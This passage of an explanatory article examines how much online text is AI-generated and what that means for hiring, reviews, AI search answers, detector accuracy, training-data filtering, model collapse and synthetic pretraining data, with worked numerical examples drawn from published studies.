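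Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which written applications reveal nothing about ability. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Actual hiring may have changed less, because the simulation removes the signal completely.

Even before ChatGPT, length was probably a weak sign that a review was genuine, because Amazon sellers who bought fake reviews were asking for long ones with photos. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) compares 25 real Amazon reviews with 25 fake ones written by a model. The fake reviews averaged 66 words and the real ones 36, but lengths varied so much that the difference was not statistically significant.

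Verification should count for more as chatbots make fake reviews easier to write, because a faker still has to buy the product or hotel stay to get a verified label, while an honest reviewer has already paid for it. Lerman and colleagues found that unverified reviews became more negative than verified ones after OpenAI's releases, which fits this reasoning but has other possible explanations.

However, Amazon sellers got around verification by refunding the purchase, which still cost them more than a chatbot's review would. Verification can also disadvantage small firms. A plumber who takes cash may have no payment record for a review site to check, so his honest customers will look no more credible than invented ones.

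### People who find writing difficult

AI writing tools also help honest people. Dolezal and colleagues point out that AI could let people with limited literacy, or those writing in a second language, participate more fully in online discussion. The higher share of AI text in financial complaints from less educated areas suggests that some people may already use it this way. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) cites a study by Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton in which algorithmic help with writing résumés led to more hires.

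Whether machine-generated text hurts readers depends on what they could once infer from the quality of the writing. Tailoring a job application took effort, and that effort predicted good work. But how fluently someone writes a complaint about a bank is a poor guide to whether the bank made a mistake. If officials used to take well-written complaints more seriously, AI could make their decisions fairer by removing a misleading signal.

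Labelling AI text could take this benefit away. In the second experiment by Knight and colleagues, readers rated unverified reviews 0.62 points lower when they were labelled "edited by ChatGPT". A customer who asked a chatbot to correct her English would face the same penalty, even if everything she wrote was true. A label showing whether the site has confirmed the reviewer's experience would give readers more of the information they want.

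### From unread pages to AI search answers

AI search engines can bring little-read pages to a large audience. They look up web pages, combine what they find into one answer and cite the sources. In a Pew Research Center survey from February 2026, 60% of US adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results.

In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. The answers cited 26,266 different pages. The researchers could extract text from 19,154 of them, and the detector Pangram labelled 16% of those AI-generated. The share was highest for Copilot, at 27.8% of its citations, followed by Gemini (14.7%), Perplexity (9.4%) and ChatGPT (7.3%).

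The true share may be higher than 16%. When the researchers tested Pangram on 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-generated, it missed 31%. If it missed the same proportion of the cited pages, about 23% of them would be AI-generated. But people may have written some of the 105 articles, in which case Pangram missed less than 31% of the AI-generated ones.

Most of the AI-generated pages came from sites that the search engines rarely cited. The 25 most-cited domains, which include Wikipedia and Reddit, received 24% of citations but had only 3% of the AI-generated pages. Of the cited domains, 59% appeared just once. A site that comes up once in 712 questions isn't necessarily obscure, though, and the AI-generated pages included some from the *Times of India* and a United Nations agency.

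The Bing study also found many mostly AI-generated sites in ordinary search results, but there readers have to open a page and can see what kind of site it is. With an AI answer, they may read only the search engine's summary, so a page with ten visitors a month could shape what thousands of people read about a medicine. Allaham and Diakopoulos did not check whether the pages were accurate or how much each one influenced the answer. Their study therefore shows that AI-generated pages can reach readers through AI answers, but not how much misinformation reaches them this way.

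### Why a flag should not be used to accuse a writer

Johnston (2026) reports in *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* that some editors now use detectors to screen submissions, and that writers say they have been falsely accused. Detectors are much better suited to estimating the share of text that is machine-generated than to judging one person, because errors that hardly affect a total can be disastrous for an individual.

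The two Pangram models that Bestvater and colleagues compared gave similar totals and agreed on 96% of the pages, but most of that agreement was on pages that neither flagged. Their kappa score, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.61 out of 1. If both models flagged the same number of pages, these figures imply that each flagged about 5% of the total, and that more than a third of the pages flagged by one were not flagged by the other. Someone estimating the share of AI text could use either model, but an editor deciding whether a particular writer used AI could reach a different conclusion depending on the model.

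A researcher can also correct for a detector's errors without knowing which texts it got wrong. Suppose a site has a million reviews, 3% of them AI text, and a detector wrongly flags 0.5% of the human ones. It will flag about 4,850 reviews that people wrote. A researcher can subtract 4,850 from the total flagged, but a site that bans everyone the detector flags will ban some people wrongly, because it can't tell which flags are mistakes.

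Detection errors also affect some people more than others. Someone who writes in a formulaic way, or in a second language, may be flagged repeatedly, and an editor could mistake the repeated flags for stronger proof. Even a correct flag doesn't show that a review is fake or that its writer broke a rule. An editor or review site that has doubts should ideally ask for evidence from outside the text, such as earlier drafts or a receipt for the service reviewed.

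## What the estimates mean for training data

Developers can train language models on a dog walker's home page even if hardly anyone visits it. Many training corpora start from Common Crawl, so AI text on little-read sites can end up in the training data for the next generation of models. How much ends up there depends on how developers process the downloaded pages before training on them.

### From a crawl to a training corpus

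A crawler downloads pages without checking how many people read them. Developers can add a measure of attention afterwards. For GPT-2, OpenAI used only web pages that someone had linked to in a Reddit post with a score of at least three. FineWeb, a large public corpus built from 96 Common Crawl snapshots, instead selects pages almost entirely by their text. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, describe the steps:

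| Step | Tokens left |
|---|---|
| Extract each page's main text, then drop adult sites, other languages, and garbled or repetitive pages | 36 trillion |
| Remove near-duplicates within each snapshot | 20 trillion |
| Apply further quality rules | 15 trillion |
| Keep only text that a classifier rates as highly educational (a separate corpus, FineWeb-Edu) | 1.3 trillion |

When building FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues first tried removing duplicates across all the snapshots. This left only 4 trillion tokens and hardly improved the models. In a snapshot from 2013, the tenth of the text that survived was worse than the nine-tenths they had removed, with more advertisements and lists of keywords. They therefore removed duplicates only within each snapshot. A page that has stayed online for ten years can now appear in the dataset many times, while a page from last month appears once, so the dataset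 favours text from before ChatGPT.

A filter that removes duplicates works better against copied text than against AI text. If a roofer posts the same page for forty towns and changes only the town's name, the filter should remove nearly all the copies, but it could keep all forty if a chatbot words each page differently.

Quality filters may favour AI text. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. Three classifiers that select educational text all gave the rewrites higher scores on average. About 5% to 7% of the pages, depending on the classifier, went from rejected to accepted.

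Part of the problem is that these classifiers learn from a language model's ratings. On 100 pages, the model's scores averaged 0.77 points higher than human raters' on a 0-to-5 scale. *GneissWeb* (2025) describes a filter whose training examples of good text included synthetic text, which could have a similar effect. But a chatbot's sales copy for a roofer may benefit less than these rewrites did, because it doesn't read like an encyclopedia.

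### Why 24% of pages is not 24% of the training text

Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24% of web pages contain AI text, but this figure doesn't measure AI text's share of the tokens in a training corpus. Even if a model had written every word on those pages, their share of the tokens would depend on their length, on how much of their text passed the filters, and on how much other text the developer added.

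Suppose a model wrote 240 of the 1,000 pages in a new crawl. Those pages average 900 words and the others average 700, so AI text makes up 216,000 of the 748,000 words. The filter keeps 8% of the human text. It keeps 12% of the AI text if it favours AI text, and 4% if it doesn't. The filtered crawl makes up a quarter of the final corpus, and the rest is older text written by people.

| AI text as a share of | Filter favours AI text | Filter favours human text |
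|---|---|---|
| Pages in the new crawl | 24% | 24% |
| Words in the new crawl | 29% | 29% |
| Words that pass the filter | 38% | 17% |
| Words in the whole corpus | 9% | 4% |

Developers choose the last of these proportions. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a corpus of openly licensed text, filtered its sources and then rebalanced them. A developer who gives more weight to books and old crawls can lower the share of AI text without detecting any of it.

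### Model collapse in a worked case

Model collapse is the loss of variety and accuracy in models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes early collapse, when a model loses rare content, from late collapse, when its output barely resembles the original data.

A normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, shows how this happens. Suppose the original has a variance of 1. Someone draws 100 samples from it, fits a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, draws 100 samples from that one, and so on. The fitted variance in each round is:

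> fitted variance = (1/100) × the sum of (sample − sample mean)²

The samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true mean, so each fitted variance is on average 99% of the previous one. After 100 rounds, the expected variance is 0.99^100, or about 37%, of the original.

Most runs end up with less than that, because a few runs in which the variance happens to grow pull up the average. The median run keeps only about 13% of its original variance. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 removes the bias and keeps the expected variance at 1, but the median run still falls to about 36% because gains and losses multiply. For example, a fall of 20% followed by a rise of 20% leaves 96%. Shumailov and colleagues prove that even with this correction, the variance eventually shrinks to zero.

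Collapse can take a long time, though. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, show that it takes roughly as many rounds as there are samples in each round. They also studied a simple model that learns only how often each word occurs. If a word appears λ times in the original text, then:

> chance that the word survives k rounds ≥ 1 − e^(−λ/k)

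A word that appears 1,000 times is almost certain to survive 100 rounds. For a word that appears 10 times, the formula gives a minimum chance of only 10%. The names of villages and small firms would therefore be among the first words to disappear.

Real language models also lose rare content because of how people generate text with them. *A Tale of Tails* (2024) points out that common settings cut off the least likely words, so the output is less varied than what the model learned.

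Shumailov and colleagues tested for model collapse using OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, used it to generate a synthetic dataset of the same size, fine-tuned the next model on that, and repeated the process. Later models could still do part of the task, but they predicted real articles less well. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original articles, performance declined only slightly.

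### What changes when developers keep the old data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that most research on collapse assumes new data replace old data, whereas in reality data accumulate. They compared the two cases in linear regression, where a model predicts a number from d inputs. The first model learns from T real data points, whose noise has variance σ². Each later round adds T points with answers from the previous model and fresh noise. After n rounds, the expected error on real data is:

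> old data replaced: error = σ²d / (T − d − 1) × n

> all data kept: error = σ²d / (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

If each round's new data replace the old data, the error grows without limit. If developers keep all the data, the error never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the first model's error. This is because the data added in round i make up only 1/i of the total, so their noise adds 1/i² as much to the squared error.

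For example, with σ² = 1, 10 inputs and 111 points per round, the first model's error is 0.1. After 100 rounds, the error is 10 if each round's data replaces the previous round's, and 0.16 if the data accumulates. Accumulation avoids collapse, but the error is still higher than the first model's despite 100 times as much data. If all 11,100 points had been real, the error would have been about 0.0009.

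Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same pattern in language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters. They started with TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of simple children's stories, and had each model write a new collection of the same size to train the next. The models became worse at predicting the original stories when each new collection replaced the earlier data, but stayed as good or improved when it was added to that data.

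The larger amount of data doesn't explain the difference. When the researchers discarded the original stories but let the synthetic collection grow, the models still got worse, though more slowly. However, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "original" stories, so the experiment shows that models can preserve the text they start with, but not whether they can preserve the variety of human writing. In a similar experiment with pictures of faces, accumulation greatly slowed the decline, but the generated faces still lost details such as glasses.

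### How much AI text does harm

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, report collapse when as little as 1% of the data is synthetic. They seem to disagree with Gerstgrasser and colleagues because the two groups define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the word when a model's error keeps growing, while Dohmatob and colleagues use it when adding more data no longer reduces the error, which can happen even when the error is small and stable. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a complaint that researchers use the term for several different failures.

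Dohmatob and colleagues also studied regression. With a very large training set, they found:

> extra error ≈ (synthetic share)² × mismatch

The mismatch measures how much the synthetic data differ from real data. If AI text makes up 1% of the training data, it adds an error of 0.0001 times the mismatch. At 24%, it adds 0.058 times the mismatch, or 576 times as much. A 1% share still stops the error from falling to its usual minimum, but the effect may be too small to notice. Halving the share of AI text would remove three-quarters of the extra error.

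Their experiments with GPT-2 models trained on children's stories supported the theory, but this formula can't predict the damage to a large modern model. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) notes that theories of collapse also simplify by following a single chain of models, whereas real corpora mix text from many.

Experiments with larger language models suggest that the kind of synthetic text matters as much as the amount. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. They mixed ordinary Common Crawl text with two kinds of synthetic text: web pages that a model had rephrased and textbook chapters it had written from scratch.

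When rephrased pages made up a third of the training text, large training runs reached the same accuracy 5 to 10 times faster than with web text alone. Synthetic textbook chapters also helped at a one-third share, after about 20 billion tokens of training. At two-thirds, they made the model worse than web text alone did, a pattern that Kang and colleagues link to theories of model collapse. These models trained on synthetic text for only one round, so the results don't show what happens when each generation trains on the output of the last.

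### Synthetic text made on purpose

Many developers now deliberately add synthetic text to training data. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) compared ways of rewriting web pages. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on equal parts of rewritten text and good web text, then averaged each model's scores on 12 benchmarks.

| Training text | Average score |
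|---|---|
| Rewritten as maths problems with solutions | 15.3 |
| Rewritten as tables with a question and answer | 14.8 |
| Rewritten as lists of frequently asked questions | 14.5 |
| Rewritten as tutorials | 14.3 |
| DCLM, the best web corpus they tested, with no rewriting | 13.8 |
| Rewritten in the style of Wikipedia | 13.1 |
| Rewritten as summaries | 13.0 |

Restructuring a page helped, but rewording or shortening it didn't beat good web text. A page that a chatbot wrote for a plumbing firm is probably closer to a reworded page than to a maths problem with a worked solution, so these gains give little reason to expect AI text from the open web to help training.

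A corpus can also be entirely synthetic. *It's All Training* (2026) presents SYNTH, which contains almost 80 billion tokens based on 58,698 Wikipedia articles. One model writes questions about a passage, and another is given the passage and answers them. A fifth of the questions call for a refusal, a correction or a cautious answer, so that models trained on SYNTH learn not to answer everything confidently.

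A model with about 600 million parameters trained on SYNTH scored 11 to 17 points higher than similar models trained on Wikipedia or on educational PDFs. In the tests by Niklaus and colleagues, however, SYNTH scored 10.0, well below DCLM's 13.8. Those tests used much shorter training runs, different benchmarks and a different web corpus for comparison, so SYNTH's measured quality depends heavily on the test. SYNTH's creators also found that their models did badly on questions that need broad knowledge of the web.

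Developers who generate synthetic text for training know which passage each answer comes from, set the proportions, and can delete a batch that makes the model worse. AI text from a web crawl has no label and often no traceable source, and many site owners publish it to sell something or attract visits. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (2026) summarises earlier research as showing that adding synthetic text carelessly can lead to model collapse, while careful selection can reduce the risk or even improve the model.

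Unlabelled AI text can also do harm without causing collapse. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) tested models that find relevant passages for a search. One of them, Contriever, strongly preferred human-written passages after training on human text, but preferred AI-generated passages after training on a language model's version of that text. If search companies train on the open web without checking for this, their systems could come to favour AI text over equally relevant human writing.

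### Where human text is scarce

The same amount of machine text does more harm in a language with few human-written pages. Ten million machine-translated pages would make up 1% of the total in a language with a billion human-written pages, but two-thirds in a language with five million.

Thompson and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, found that much web text appears in many languages, and that the poor quality of these translations suggests they were made by machine. Such text makes up a large share of what is online in less-used languages and seems to come disproportionately from low-quality English pages. Older translation software, rather than chatbots, probably produced much of it, so surveys of AI text may not count it, but a model trained on it would still learn the software's mistakes.

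Wikipedia, where developers might look for better text in these languages, isn't all human-written either. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, 2024) notes that the Cebuano and Swedish editions contain millions of automatically created pages.

Brooks and colleagues also ran GPTZero and Binoculars on 2,909 English Wikipedia articles created in August 2024. They set both detectors to flag about 1% of articles from before March 2022. GPTZero flagged 5.4% of the new articles and Binoculars flagged 3.3%. Subtracting the expected errors from GPTZero's figure gives their estimate of at least 4.4%. Forty-five new articles and no old ones were flagged by both detectors, so nearly all of those 45 are probably AI text.

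Of the 45 articles, eight promoted a business or other organisation and eight pushed a political viewpoint. Wikipedia's volunteers had already put warnings on most of them, so Wikipedia is better protected than an ordinary website. The estimate covers only new articles, which are a small part of the encyclopedia, and it is more than two years old.

The shares were lower in French, German and Italian, though detectors miss more AI text in those languages. Binoculars flagged 57 Italian articles by one contributor, who said they were translations from French Wikipedia. Translation can therefore carry AI text from one edition into another.

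### Filtering, cut-off dates and provenance records

A developer could run a detector on every page and delete what it flags. If 240 of 1,000 pages were AI text, a detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% would delete 216 of them and about 8 human pages. AI text would then make up 3% of the remaining pages. If the detector's sensitivity were only 40% because newer models are harder to detect, AI text would make up 16% of the remaining pages, most of it written by the newest models.

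Detectors wrongly delete some kinds of human pages more than others. Open Pangram makes so many errors on bilingual pages that using it as a filter would remove much of the human writing there. Brooks and colleagues point out that Binoculars could wrongly delete Wikipedia articles because its models were trained on them, and developers particularly want to keep those articles. Ordinary quality filters have a similar problem. *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025) warns that simple rules for removing whole documents can discard a lot of good text with the bad.

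Running an accurate commercial detector on a full crawl would also be very expensive. A developer can instead reduce the effect of AI text without deleting it. *ForTIFAI* (2025) relies on a model's own output being unusually predictable to it, and changes the training procedure to account for the model's confidence. With this change, models could be trained on over 2.3 times as much synthetic text before their performance declined. It is less clear how well this works on text from other companies' models, because that text may be less predictable.

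Developers can avoid having to detect machine-generated text by using only pages archived before a cut-off date. Common Crawl's 2021 copy of a page can't contain ChatGPT's writing, even if the owner has since replaced the text. The date printed on a live page is much weaker evidence of when its text was written. Shumailov and colleagues suggest that companies with text from before the spread of language models have a lasting advantage. Smaller developers share some of that advantage because anyone can download Common Crawl's old archives.

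A model trained only on old text would lack information about later events. Old archives also already contain machine translations and automatically created Wikipedia pages. A compromise would be to keep the old crawls and add recent text only from sources the developer has checked. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' results suggest that keeping the old text would limit the damage from any AI text that still got in.

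Provenance records would show where a text came from and whether a model wrote it. Shumailov and colleagues call for companies to share this information, though they acknowledge that nobody knows how to track AI text at scale. Watermarks, hidden patterns that a model adds to its output, could help, but *ForTIFAI* notes that few companies use them. Licence records are easier to obtain, but a properly licensed newspaper archive can still contain AI-generated articles.

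### What developers disclose

Outsiders can rarely tell how companies handle AI text in their training data. Penedo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers often treat the selection of training data as a trade secret. Even Llama 3 and Mixtral, which anyone could download, came without their training data.

The Korean company SKT trained its A.X K2 model on about 8.2 trillion tokens, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). SKT used newer snapshots of English and Korean web text than it had for its previous model, and added synthetic text from stronger models. Both changes probably increased the amount of AI text in the training data, though only the second was meant to.

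The categories that developers report can also overlap. SKT's English web text came mainly from a version of Nemotron-CC. According to Niklaus and colleagues, the developers of that corpus used a model to rephrase two trillion tokens for it. Text listed as coming from the web may therefore be a model's rewrite of a page that a chatbot wrote.
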